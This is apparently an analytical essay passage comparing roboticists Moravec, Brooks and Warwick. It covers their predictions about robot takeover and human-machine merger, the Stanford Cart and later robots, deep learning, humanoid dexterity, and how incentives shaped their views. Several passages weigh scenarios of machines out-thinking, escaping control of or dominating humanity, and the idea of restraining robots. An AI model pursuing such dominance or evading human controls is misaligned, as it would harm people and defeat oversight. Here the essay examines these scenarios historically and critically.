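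The gap could also open too suddenly for surgery to prepare anyone. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers worries about a machine that thinks like a human but at electronic speed, which he puts at six to eight orders of magnitude faster. He imagines his laboratory building one around noon on a Friday and everybody going off to celebrate without turning off the computers. If they came back at nine on Monday, a machine running a million times faster than a person would have done nearly 8,000 years of thinking.

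In his 2008 essay, Brooks described the arrival of human-level machines as a period rather than an event, and he strongly suspected it would not come before 2030. He had told Salon in 2002 that people would build robots one after another over several decades, keep the features they liked, and put controls into any that became "uppity". He thought a lone genius was about as likely to build a monstrous robot in secret as somebody was to build a 747 in the backyard.

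This argument is different from the one about merger, and probably better. If robots improve slowly enough for people to notice and correct problems, people could be safe without implants. If robots improve too fast for that, surgery won't keep up either. Merger would therefore be decisive only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where people could no longer control the robots but could still rebuild themselves in time.

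### Robots that people could not keep as slaves

Brooks himself raised a difficulty with the plan to put controls into robots. In *Flesh and Machines* he wrote that one of the great attractions of robots is that they can be slaves. But he also believed that a machine could have real feelings, and that it would be wrong to enslave one that did. He compared this with American slavery, which slave owners and their neighbours came to consider immoral as they recognised the humanity of the people they had enslaved.

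Brooks thought engineers could mostly avoid the problem by making many robots as unemotional as refrigerators, which work day and night without anyone feeling guilty. The difficulty would come with more intelligent robots that had emotions and that people cared about. "We had better be careful just what we build," he wrote, because people would then be responsible for the robots' well-being, much as they are for their children's.

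Moravec's solution was to build robots that enjoyed serving. Brooks did not discuss this in the passage on slavery, but people would still have given such robots feelings, so they would be among the robots he worried about. An article that MIT News carried in 2000 suggests one way to tell the cases apart, arguing that robots would have to really want equal rights before people took the request seriously. Moravec's robots would never ask for equal rights, but it is hard to say whether that makes their position acceptable or only means that their designers have made sure nobody complains.

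Brooks also conflated what a robot feels with what people feel about it. He described an engineer, Jim Lynch, who was working on My Real Baby, a robotic doll made by Brooks's company. A prototype on Lynch's desk began to cry for its bottle, and he went looking for one before he realised what he was doing. Brooks was clear that the doll had no real emotions, so Lynch's concern did it no good. A robot that really suffered but looked like a filing cabinet might get no concern from anyone. People's duties to a machine should depend on whether it can suffer, even though sympathy is usually what makes them notice suffering.

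Whether robots have feelings affects how safe the controls on them would be. Engineers can restrain robots with a clear conscience if they keep them unfeeling, but if the robots have feelings, some people will want to free them, and on Brooks's own view they may be right to.

### Drift and defence

Warwick proposed that people become cyborgs as a deliberate defence against machines, but Brooks told Salon that people would "drift in the robotic direction" as robots became more intelligent. They would not have to believe that robots were dangerous, because they would get implants to hear, see, pass exams or annoy their parents.

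Brooks's version is easier to believe as a forecast than Warwick's, since people rarely have surgery to protect their species. But nothing ensures that a gradual merger would happen in time or give people the abilities they needed. Customers will pay for better hearing and faster messages, and neither would help much against a machine that could out-think them. Warwick at least set out to get the abilities people would need, whereas Brooks treated protection as a side effect of enhancements people wanted for other reasons.

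Warwick reviewed the British edition of Brooks's book for Times Higher Education on 11 October 2002, about four months after surgeons removed the electrodes from his own arm. He agreed with Brooks that the future belonged to cyborgs rather than robots. He liked the chapters on robots and was interested in Brooks's account of an MIT attempt to turn bacteria into tiny robots. But he wrote that Brooks was a "mere reporter" on cyborgs, describing what he had read or seen without having taken part.

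Warwick also complained that Brooks ignored work outside MIT. Brooks described an experiment in which signals from an owl monkey's brain moved a robot arm, and he expected researchers would one day let the monkeys feel the forces on the arm. Warwick replied that such research was already under way with human subjects, presumably meaning himself. He also objected that Brooks left out Philip Kennedy, who had worked on the cursor experiments at Emory University.

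These are fair points about the book's coverage, though Warwick was not a neutral judge of how much attention experiments like his deserved. They have little bearing on the book's argument, since a person can reason well about implants without having one. Warwick repeated Brooks's claim that merger would remove the danger and called this part of the book speculation, but he did not say what was wrong with the claim. That is a little surprising, because if Brooks was right, Warwick's race against time was unnecessary.

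### Kurzweil's disagreement about the brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected biological and machine intelligence to combine, was friendlier. In his February 2002 review, he praised Brooks's replies to critics of artificial intelligence and agreed with Brooks that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, but the two disagreed about what else a machine would need.

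Brooks complained that Kurzweil did not explain how to create the software of intelligence. Kurzweil answered that scientists would find it by reverse engineering the brain, which means studying how it works and copying the principles. Brooks also thought that Kurzweil neglected the hormones and other chemicals that surround the brain's cells. Kurzweil replied that these carry relatively little information and are easier to model than the cells themselves. When Brooks objected that a mind depends on having a body, Kurzweil replied that a roboticist ought to know how to provide one, and that a simulated body in a simulated world might be enough.

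The claim that people will stay ahead of robots by merging with machines depends on implants improving human minds quickly while robots lag behind. Neither Kurzweil's view nor Brooks's makes that likely. If Kurzweil is right and engineers can copy whatever makes human brains intelligent, they can put it into pure robots as well, and altered people will lose their one advantage over them. If Brooks is right that intelligence depends on hormones and bodies in ways that nobody yet understands, robots will take longer to match people, but connecting a computer to human thought will also take longer.

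Kurzweil also disputed one of the book's main themes, Brooks's account of human history as a series of blows to people's belief that they are special. Astronomers showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are related to apes, and now machines were challenging human thought and feeling. Kurzweil thought this last challenge made humans special after all, because no other species has created its own competitor. Brooks predicted that people would absorb that competitor.

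### What Brooks relied on by 2026

Brooks kept making the merger argument for at least a decade. In the 2008 essay he repeated that there would be no "us" for machines to take over from. He added that robots would become more biological as people became more robotic, so the two might even share some parts. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming* (2010), he still expected flesh and machines to combine.

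Brooks gave other reasons for his calm in later interviews. Asked by IEEE Spectrum, in an exchange reposted by the blog Afflictor, whether he had qualms about computers with human-level or greater intelligence, he said he had "no qualms at all", because the world would change unimaginably over the next hundred years or more. This is a strange reason for confidence, because nobody can rule out a takeover in a world nobody can imagine, yet Brooks had written in 2000 that one would never happen. When he was chairman of his later company Rethink Robotics, he told Ford, who was interviewing leading researchers, that he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon because no machine was anywhere near as good as an insect.

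Brooks's predictions of 2025 and 2026 follow this second line. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* covers developments up to the start of 2036 in quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* uses the same five headings, none of which is about people merging with machines.

In the summer of 2026 he went back over forecasts that he had first made in 2018. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, left these dates in place:

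- An AI system with a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse, will not appear before 2030.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will not appear before 2048.
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of people, will not appear in his lifetime, which he counts as lasting until 2050.

Brooks thought he had, if anything, been too optimistic about household robots. He had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not be available before 2028, and he now expected them to take much longer. He did not mention people merging with machines or robots taking over.

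Brooks has not withdrawn the merger argument in these posts, and a list of dated predictions may not have been the place for it. But he no longer needs it to explain why he is calm. In 2000 he accepted the reporters' assumption that robots would become really smart, and answered that there would be nobody left for them to replace. By 2026 he was disputing the assumption, at least for the next few decades. His newer position is easier to test because it has dates, but it only postpones the reporters' question, which people will still face if a robot with a six-year-old's understanding arrives in 2060.

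Brooks's evidence also comes largely from machines that have to move around. He pointed out that one of his companies had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he had good reason to know how hard a cluttered living room is for a robot. But the machine Warwick described in 1997 was an intelligence spread across a network, which would not need to move around.

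## What each man's robots taught him about machine intelligence

Moravec, Brooks and Warwick all built mobile robots, but they ran into different problems. Moravec's early robot needed hours to cross a room because its computer was slow. Brooks came to think that robots of that kind were doing the wrong calculations. Warwick's robots were small and simple, but they learned to steer by themselves and could pass on what they had learned. One explanation for the disagreement is that each man applied the lesson of his own laboratory to machines in general.

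### The Stanford Cart

Moravec spent most of the 1970s at Stanford University trying to get a robot across a room. The Stanford Cart looked like a tall card table on wheels. It carried a television camera, and a mainframe computer controlled it by radio. *Stanford Cart*, a history of the vehicle, records that the cart toppled off a ramp in October 1973 and battery acid spread through its electronics.

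Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, his doctoral thesis, explained how the finished system worked:

- The operator types in a destination, such as 50 metres forward and 20 to the right.
- The camera slides along a 50 cm track and takes about nine pictures.
- The program picks out about 30 distinctive patches in one picture and looks for the same patches in the others.
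- Nearby objects shift more between the pictures than distant ones do, so the program can calculate where each patch is.
- The program adds these points to a map and plans a path that keeps well clear of all of them.
- The Cart rolls forward about a metre, stops and takes nine more pictures. The program works out how far the Cart has really moved from how the patches have shifted, and then plans again.

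The program recorded only that something stood at certain points in space, and could not recognize a chair. It could therefore plan a path straight through an obstacle if none of its patches fell there.

Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes of calculation, and an interesting run lasted three to five hours. The battery for the video system lasted five hours at most. Moravec shared the mainframe with other people, so he could run the Cart only between two and six in the morning on some nights, and on some weekend mornings. He got the whole system working two weeks before the laboratory moved to another building, and spent the first week fixing bugs. The table shows what happened in the second week.

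| Run | Obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, long | A chair and two cardboard shapes | The Cart got round all three and stopped at a cluttered wall after about 16 metres |
| Indoors, long | Two overlapping rows | It got round the first row, but the battery ran low before it passed the second |
| Indoors, short (twice) | Nearly the same two rows | The program never detected a cardboard tree, and Moravec stopped the run |
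| Outdoors | A chair, cardboard shapes and debris | The Cart hit a cardboard shape, and continued after Moravec moved it |

Moravec later told Platt that the robot took five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its destination three times out of four. The thesis gives a less favourable account, recording two false starts and three runs of about 20 metres (66 feet), one of which included a collision.

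The program always detected chairs, but about half the time it failed to detect the plain white cardboard shapes, which had too little surface detail for it to track. Moravec called the shapes "a terrible mistake". He had made them for fun, to match some computer drawings.

Moravec found that before each collision, the program had correctly located a few points on the obstacle but discarded them because it could not match them with points from before the last move. More computing power would not have prevented this. Outdoors, the program also lost track of the Cart's position. It predicted how far each move should have taken the Cart, but did not use that prediction when selecting which points to treat as reliable. When Moravec added this information and reran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run, almost all the position errors disappeared.

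Slowness caused one of the outdoor problems. The sun moved so far during each pause that shadows shifted by up to half a metre, and the program tended to track the edges of shadows.

### Why Moravec blamed the computer

Moravec nevertheless concluded that robots mainly lacked computing power. He told Blair that engineers could already build pretty good legged and wheeled machines with pretty good sensors, but that "the computation isn't up to it".

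In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec explained why the shortage was much worse for robots than for other machines. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They notice how hard chess is but overlook how hard it is to find and pick up a chess piece, because everyone can do it.

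Moravec used pi to compare people and computers at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand and made a mistake after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic but a million times less capable at perception and movement.

The second figure came from Moravec's retina calculation, which put the retina's work at a billion calculations per second and the whole brain's at ten trillion. He expected computers to improve a millionfold in forty years, so he could also use the calculation to estimate when they would match the brain.

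The comparison with the retina is much better than a pure guess, because scientists knew roughly what the retina does and programmers had written programs that do something similar. Neither was true of most of the brain, so the calculation estimates how powerful a computer would have to be if somebody already knew what to program it to do.

The Cart's long pauses would have made computing power seem very important to anyone who had sat up until six in the morning waiting for it to move. The Cart's mainframe ran at about 2.5 million instructions per second (MIPS), according to the history of the Cart. A computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the retina would have been about 400 times faster and would have cut each pause from 10 or 15 minutes to about two seconds.

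But Moravec's next robots gave him evidence against his conclusion. In the early 1980s his group made the old method about ten times faster and ten times more accurate, but it still failed suddenly. A few misleading measurements could make the program register a clear path when there was a wall in front of the robot. In 1984 he replaced the expensive cameras with ultrasonic range finders that cost $10 each, and mapped the space around the robot instead of only the objects in it. To his surprise, this better way of making maps let the new robot navigate reliably and fairly quickly, which the tenfold increase in speed had not done.

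Moravec could reply that his better maps soon needed more computing power too. By 1995 he wanted a robot to turn pictures from two cameras into a three-dimensional map with a million cells and update it every second. He estimated that this would take 500 MIPS, 200 times the power of the Cart's mainframe. Computing power was therefore a real obstacle for him, but not the only one.

### Brooks's robot insects

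Brooks was at Stanford for part of the time Moravec worked on the Cart. His *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) includes pictures of the grippers he used on robots there in the 1970s. He knew Moravec and worked on related problems. His first paper at an international conference, in 1979, was about recognising objects in images, using an approach he now describes as largely discarded.

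The Cart did not change his mind straight away. According to MIT Technology Review, he was still pursuing roughly similar approaches in 1984, trying to work out how a robot could mathematically account for the imprecision of its own movements. This problem had caused the Cart trouble outdoors.

Brooks later drew a very different lesson from such robots. He came to think that it was a mistake to build a detailed model of the world and plan within it before doing anything. In *Intelligence without reason*, he discussed the Cart together with Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and Hilare, built by a group in Toulouse. The Cart needed hours to do what a cockroach does in seconds, even though, as Brooks pointed out, the computers for all three were separate from the robots and so could be as large and powerful as anything available.

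His alternative, behaviour-based robotics, links sensing directly to action through layers of simple rules. Genghis, a six-legged robot from the end of the 1980s, walked by using rules like these:

- If a leg is in the air, it swings forward.
- When one leg swings forward, all the others move back a little. The legs on the ground therefore push the body forward.
- A leg that has swung forward comes down again.
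- A simple timer tells the legs to lift in turn.

Together these rules produce a walk, though none of them describes one. Brooks's group then added more layers, which used feelers to lift a leg higher when it met an obstacle and heat sensors to make the robot follow a warm body, such as a passing person. The higher layers relied on the lower ones, so the group could add an ability without redesigning the walk.

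Such robots needed very little computing power. *“Herbert” the Collection Machine* quotes Brooks and his colleagues Connell and Ning on another 1980s robot, which had an arm and a laser scanner. Its processors were all simple, slow, onboard 8-bit chips, but it could see in three dimensions while moving and using its arm.

This is good evidence that the way engineers organise a robot can matter more than the speed of its computer. But Genghis had an easier job than the Cart, because it did not have to get to any particular place. A robot can follow a warm leg without a map, but one delivering sheets to the third floor needs to know where it is. The best indoor robots of the 1990s navigated with maps, as did Moravec's sonar robot. Genghis showed only that a robot can do a surprising amount without a model of the world.

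### Looking for "the juice"

By 2002 Brooks was dissatisfied with his own approach too. In *Flesh and Machines*, he admitted that Genghis could scramble over rough ground but had none of the long-term independence of an animal. People enjoyed meeting Kismet, his laboratory's robot with an expressive face, but eventually got bored with it.

Researchers in artificial life, who simulate living things on computers, had a similar problem. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray wrote a small program that copied itself with occasional errors, and let the copies compete for a computer's memory. Parasites less than half the original's size soon evolved, which relied on larger programs to copy them. Ray and others worked on the idea for years, using thousands of computers, but got nothing much more interesting. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies, some of which could swim or fight over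 a block. No one significantly improved on his results for more than five years.

Brooks suggested four possible reasons why robots and artificial life had stalled:

1. Researchers had a few settings wrong. Neural networks might work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three, for example.
2. The robots and simulated creatures lived in environments that were too simple.
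3. Computers were not powerful enough.
4. Researchers were missing something fundamental about living things.

Brooks noted that ordinary scientific work would solve the problem in time if any of the first three explanations was right: wrong settings, too little complexity or too little computing power. But he thought somebody should already have stumbled on the right settings, and attempts to make everything more complex had mostly produced a mess. He also found it increasingly hard to blame a lack of computing power, which had kept growing since the field began.

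Brooks therefore bet on the fourth reason. He called the missing ingredient "the juice", by which he meant new mathematics rather than a new force or substance. He compared working without it to simulating falling objects without knowing about mass. The simulation would work at first, because heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, but it would go wrong as soon as two objects collided. No amount of computing power or adjustment would fix it until someone thought of including mass.

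The analogy explains what Brooks meant but gives no reason to believe that anything is missing. He also described a case that supports Moravec. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked much like a program from the 1960s but looked at 200 million positions per second instead of a few hundred. Kasparov said it played as though it had a plan. More computing power had turned a weak player into one that seemed to understand chess, without any new principle.

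Brooks mentioned this example himself and still doubted that computing power alone would be enough. His doubt helps explain why he gave no date for human-level machines when Moravec did. Moravec could extend a graph of computing power to 2040, but nobody can predict a major scientific insight that way.

### Warwick's seven dwarfs

The robots that Warwick's group built at Reading were much simpler. Each of the "Seven Dwarfs" had three wheels and measured about six inches by six. Tech Monitor compared them to "desktop tricycles for mice". They could charge about at random, run away from an approaching person, or follow each other in a line.

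Goldbaum, in *Robot Teachers*, described an experiment with two of the robots. Happy was at the University at Buffalo in New York State and Bashful was at Reading. Each had four ultrasonic sensors to measure the distance to nearby objects, and two built-in rules, that it is good to go forward and good to move away from objects. The robots had to learn for themselves how to satisfy both rules.

A robot like this does not have much to learn. Suppose each sensor reported only "near" or "far" and the robot could choose among five movements. Four sensors would give 16 situations, so a table of 80 numbers could record how well each movement had worked in each situation. After a bump, the robot would lower one number. The real robots may have been more complicated, but their task was still to avoid the walls of a small pen.

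Bashful sent what it had learned to a computer at Reading by radio, and the computer passed it over the internet to Happy in Buffalo. Happy stood still while it received the information, moved erratically for a while and then glided around its pen without hitting the cardboard wall. Later it started hitting the wall, perhaps because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, and then it slowed down. What Bashful had learned helped Happy, but Happy still had to adjust to its own wheels and floor.

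Warwick presented the dwarfs to the public alongside his forecasts. Tech Monitor covered them together with his statement that robots might decide to destroy the human race, and quoted him saying that nobody could predict what the dwarfs would do next. Times Higher Education printed a photograph of him with what it called his "thinking dwarf robots", above a warning that machines might become more intelligent than people.

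Warwick's dwarf robots do support one part of his warning. Robots can copy a skill to one another in moments, whereas a child who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot transfer that skill directly to another child. Moravec made the same point to Platt, predicting that robots would share every fact and skill over the internet and soon know more than any single person. If machines learn to do something dangerous, this copying makes it much harder to contain.

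The dwarf robots do not support the rest of Warwick's argument. A robot can be unpredictable without being clever, as a bouncing rugby ball is. The dwarfs learned how to follow their two rules but could not replace them with others, so they are no evidence that machines would develop a wish to rule. They also lost everything they had learned when they were switched off. To conclude that machines would dominate people, Warwick had to assume that their learning would keep improving until they could outwit people, which was the point in dispute.

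### Computer vision after 2012

Enough time has passed to check Moravec's and Brooks's predictions about intelligence. Brooks said that once someone discovered the "juice" for perception, computers could separate objects from their background, understand facial expressions, tell living things from nonliving ones and recognise objects in general.

Computers can now do most of this. Phones blur the background behind a person, and software can sort photographs of dogs from photographs of statues. Facial expressions are harder. Programs can label an obvious smile, but a smile does not always mean someone is happy.

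In his 2025 post, Brooks accepted that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, had been the dominant method for labelling images since 2012. He called the changes in speech recognition, image labelling and language "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

More layers and more computing power turned out to be very important. They fall under the first and third of his four reasons from 2002, both of which he had thought unlikely. The many training examples researchers used did not fit neatly under any of the four.

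Brooks still has a partial defence. He pointed out that engineers did more than feed raw pixels into a network. They used a structure that recognises the same pattern anywhere in an image, such as a cat in the corner or in the middle. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. One could argue that this structure was the juice for vision, since it came from biology and, as Brooks had predicted, was in plain sight.

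But Brooks had expected mathematics that nobody had yet recognised. Fukushima presented his idea in 1979, at the conference where Brooks presented his first international paper. By 2002 the idea was more than twenty years old and mainly lacked computing power, examples and better training, so Moravec's bet was the better one on vision.

Moravec did not foresee how it would succeed, though. Modern deep learning depends on neural networks and massive parallelism (using very many processors at once), but in 1991 he listed both among the 1980s "fads" that had produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. He expected the first universal robots to use about ten ordinary processors.

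### Moravec's computers came early and his robots came late

If robots lacked computing power, they should have improved as more became available. Moravec told Platt in 1995 that a good personal computer reached 200 MIPS. At the rate of growth he assumed, an ordinary computer would match a reptile by about 2000, a mammal by 2010 and a primate by 2020. He expected a robot of the same ability about ten years after each date, so his timetable already gave programmers a decade to catch up.

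Computer hardware improved faster than Moravec expected. Graphics cards for computer games passed 10 trillion calculations per second, his 1991 figure for the whole human brain, in about 2017, and 30 trillion, his 1994 figure, in about 2020. In the late 1990s he raised the estimate to 100 trillion, which the fastest cards reached only in about 2025. These cards are very good at one kind of arithmetic and are not a perfect match for what he had in mind, but given their speed, it is hard to argue that slow progress in computer hardware has delayed robots.

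The robots are nevertheless late. Moravec expected one machine to be vacuuming and taking out the garbage by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but they couldn't take out the garbage. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots, the general-purpose helpers that Elon Musk and others hope to sell. Companies were therefore still trying to develop something like the machine Moravec had expected by 2010. In December, Fortune (2025) had described iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as bankrupt. That is weak evidence about the technology, since a company can also fail because its rivals sell a similar product for less.

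Moravec was also right that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. Computers can now write essays and answer questions on almost any subject, yet robots struggle to hang up a shirt. But he expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from building robots that see and move, with reasoning programs joined to them later. Language models instead acquired their abilities from text.

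### Brooks on robot hands

Brooks has changed his explanation for the delay since 2002 and now stresses the sense of touch. He cites research showing that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could still see and could feel with the rest of her hand.

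Tesla and Figure plan to train their humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks this cannot work, because a video does not record what the person's hands feel. Speech recognition and computer vision benefited from long experience with recording and transmitting sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so engineers don't yet know what data to collect. He believes the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

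One reader of the post raised a good objection. Many experts once thought a computer could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the computer has never seen or touched. They were wrong, so the experts on hands could be wrong too. The reader also gave the best reply, that the internet already contained enormous amounts of text, whereas companies would have to create most of the data on dexterity themselves.

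Walking robots also have physical problems that better data would not solve. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall is about eight times as heavy, and its motors need at least eight times as much energy to keep it upright. If it falls, its metal legs can seriously injure someone, so he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him saying that the machinery for moving real objects might eventually become four times cheaper, which is tiny compared with the gains in computing. Moravec had told Blair that the mechanics were not the main problem. That view was reasonable when computers were so slow, but it becomes less convincing as they get faster.

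Brooks has a financial stake in this argument. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over the work. He also knows the subject unusually well, because he has sold thousands of robots with arms to factories. The evidence so far supports him about hands, but he now says that what is missing is mostly sensors and data. This claim is more practical than the one about the juice, and engineers could prove him wrong without discovering any new mathematics.

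### How much the robots explain

Each man's experience with robots explains his views on timing and method fairly well. Moravec's robot would have been far more useful with a faster computer, and he could predict when faster computers would arrive. Brooks had seen simple robots outperform complicated ones and then stop improving, so he expected progress to depend on new ideas. Warwick's robots improved without anyone telling them exactly what to do, which made it easier to imagine machines improving beyond human control.

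Warwick predicted that machines would rule over people and Brooks was sure that they never would, although both men's laboratories built small robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Their views on design were also similar. Keating, Dautenhahn and colleagues, a Reading group that included Warwick, argued that engineers should treat a robot's sensors, motors and neural processing as one system because each depends on the others, which is close to Brooks's view.

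None of the robots could have shown whether succession would be good or bad. If the Cart had crossed the room in ten seconds, Moravec might have chosen an earlier date than 2040, but he would have learned nothing about whether robots could be humanity's children. He had already decided that they could by 1978, when he published an essay welcoming robots as humanity's "progeny". The Cart didn't get past its first row of chairs and cardboard trees until a year later.

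## Careers, audiences and beliefs as explanations

If their robots do not explain why Moravec welcomed succession and Warwick dreaded it, the cause may be their training, the people who funded and publicised their work, or the beliefs they held before they built anything. Any such explanation has to hold for more than one person. For example, if selling robots made Brooks optimistic about them, it should have had a similar effect on others who sold them.

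### Control engineering and artificial intelligence

Warwick came to robots from control engineering. He left school at 16 to become an apprentice in telephone exchanges, later took a degree in electrical engineering, and did his doctoral research on computer control at Imperial College London. He told Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, that computer control meant getting a computer to run a heating system or a robot without letting it go unstable or out of control.

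A simple heating system works like this:

- A sensor measures the temperature of the room.
- A controller compares it with the temperature that somebody has chosen.
- The controller turns the heating up or down, and the sensor measures again.

In a temperature control system, the person who chooses the temperature is in charge, although the controller does all the work of maintaining it. Someone who has worked on such systems for years might well wonder who would choose the target if the controller were smarter than the person. Cybernetics applies the same analysis to people and machines together. Warwick described it to Abram as looking at how the whole system works.

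Researchers in artificial intelligence at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT more often asked whether a machine could think, and what it would need to do so. The three men's concerns roughly fit the explanation that their disagreement came from their training. Warwick focused on control, asking what kept humans in the "number one position". Moravec and Brooks focused on ability. Moravec calculated how much computing power a mind needs, and Brooks looked for an ingredient that robots lacked.

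Warwick's favourite failure would also appeal to a control engineer. Students at Reading built a wheeled robot to run a half marathon two metres behind him, guided by an infrared transmitter on his back. During the race the robot detected the sun, sped towards it and crashed at the side of the road. Warwick told Abram that the robot was trying to do what the team had asked, but not what they really wanted.

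But training does not explain why Moravec and Brooks disagreed. They worked in the same field and had worked on the same robot, the Cart. In Discover's *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, a panel discussion from about 2010, Brooks recalled being "sort of a gopher" for Moravec at Stanford and sitting up with him at night in 1979 while the Cart crossed a room. Joseph Weizenbaum, who compared Moravec's book to *Mein Kampf*, was also a computer scientist and taught at the same institute as Brooks.

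Each man's training seems to have influenced which question he asked more than how he answered it. A control engineer, for example, could just as easily have concluded that engineers know how to keep powerful systems stable.

### Incentives and motives

All three men had something to gain from what the public thought about robots. It is much easier to show that a man had an incentive than to show that it caused his opinion, so the table lists the two separately.

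| | Documented incentive | Guess about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | He was seeking a publisher in 1995 and developing a navigation system for sale by 1999 | He made bold forecasts to sell books and robots |
| Brooks | His company sold household and military robots | He ruled out a takeover to reassure customers |
| Warwick | His department needed students and research money | He predicted a takeover to attract them |

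Warwick told Abram that when he became head of cybernetics at Reading in 1988, the department had about seven academics and too few students. He said he had to make the course more interesting and bring in research income, a job he compared to waving a magic wand. Newspaper coverage would have helped with both, which gave him an incentive to seek it.

Some of Warwick's press coverage was unflattering. According to Salon, the Guardian called his first implant "a stunt in cybernetics" and the Glasgow Herald called him a "publicity-hungry scientist". Warwick also recalled in an interview that a group at Sussex University had complained about his "publicity machine", which he said was his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had finished her exams and was sending photocopied notes to newspapers. The interview includes no response from Sussex, so the published letter from Colton and the committee of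 the British AI society is better evidence of what his critics thought.

Journalists also decided which parts of Warwick's work became famous. At about the time of the first implant, his group had a computer system remix a pop song by a band of Elvis Costello's younger brothers. Warwick expected this demonstration of machine creativity to attract attention, but hardly anyone was interested, while the implant made news around the world. Reporters may have treated his opinions the same way, since a remark about robots enslaving humans would probably get more coverage than other remarks about robots.

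Publicity explains why so many people heard Warwick's warning better than it explains why he believed it. It also does not explain why he chose a warning, since Moravec got a long interview in Wired with a cheerful view of the end of humanity. Warwick kept his view after the incentive had weakened. In 2019, when he no longer had a department to fill, he still described to Abram a future in which people lose control of an AI network and then die.

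If commercial interest explains roboticists' views, people who sell robots should be reassuring about them. Brooks fits this pattern well. By the time of the Discover panel, his company had sold five million Roombas, and it supplied the American military with robots for dealing with roadside bombs. But the Roomba went on sale in 2002, two years after Brooks wrote that a robot takeover would never happen. He also told people they would soon have machinery in their heads, and it is not clear that this helped to sell robots.

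Commercial motives explain Moravec's views poorly. He had navigation technology to sell, yet he told interviewers that humanity would not last long once machines had spread through space. A wish to sell books cannot explain this view either, because he published its main points in 1978, when he was a doctoral student writing for a science-fiction magazine.

Running a company may also have influenced Brooks's predictions. He told the panel that soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq had said his engineers' menus "sucked", and that the company had to replace them with controllers modelled on Game Boys. In a later essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that people make badly wrong predictions when they confuse this stage with later ones. Such experience is a plausible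 reason for his caution about dates, but a poor explanation for his certainty in 2000, which was about the final outcome.

Brooks's opinion of humanoid robots has changed along with his projects. In the 1990s his laboratory built one, and he argued that they were worth building. A company he helped found now makes wheeled carts, and he criticises the boom in humanoids. His co-founder Anthony Jules says in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2026) that the boom is "kind of his fault". The match between Brooks's opinions and his products does not show that he recommends whatever he is building, because people usually build what they already think will work.

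### Moravec's attachment to robots

Moravec loved machines long before his career began. He told Platt that when he was four, his father helped him use a construction set to build a little man that danced when he turned a crank. It excited him that a few parts could seem to have a life of their own. At ten he made a toy robot out of scrap metal.

Moravec was born in Austria, and his family moved to Canada in 1953. His father, an engineer, had fled Czechoslovakia in 1944 on a tricycle loaded with 50 kilos of tools and 50 kilos of food. In Montreal, Moravec was a solitary boy learning a new language. He built gadgets that he could admire for hours and that made other people proud of him, and he half believed that they would one day get him a wife.

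Testicular cancer left Moravec, who described robots as "mind children", infertile at about 30. When Platt asked whether robots were a substitute for the children he could not have, Moravec said "Not at all", because he had been obsessed with robots long before the cancer. The dates support him. His toy robot and his schoolboy argument about artificial neurons certainly came before the illness, and his 1978 essay probably did too, since he fell ill while finishing the doctorate he received in 1980. He also became a stepfather to his wife's two children.

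In the same interview, Moravec seemed dissatisfied with being human. He complained that people's brains are badly suited to science and start to deteriorate just as people begin to figure things out. "And then, you die," he said. Someone who feels this way has less to lose from succession than someone who is happy with the human body as it is.

Warwick's case counts against the idea that affection for machines led people to welcome succession. He enjoyed machines at least as much as most engineers do, yet he warned that they would take over. As a teenager he taught himself physics by repairing an old motorbike, and he told Abram that he loved every minute of his work in telephone exchanges. A few days after a doctor put a chip in his arm, he began to feel close to the computer that tracked him.

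Warwick's childhood offers a better explanation for his interest in changing people. His father developed such severe agoraphobia that he could not leave a room. When Warwick was about eight, surgeons drilled two holes in his father's skull and cut away some brain tissue, and his father soon went everywhere and talked to everybody. Warwick said this taught him that small changes to the body can make big changes to "who you are". Someone who had seen this might well find brain implants less alarming than other people do. But he said this more than half a century later, after a career spent on implants, and people tend to remember the parts of their childhood that seem to explain their later lives.

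Moravec was less solemn about his own case. When asked why he was much keener on transcending humanity than other scientists were, he suggested that his mother had loved and breast-fed him, and then that his endorphin levels had been wrong early in life. He was joking about the second, and did not seem to have a better answer.

### Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypse

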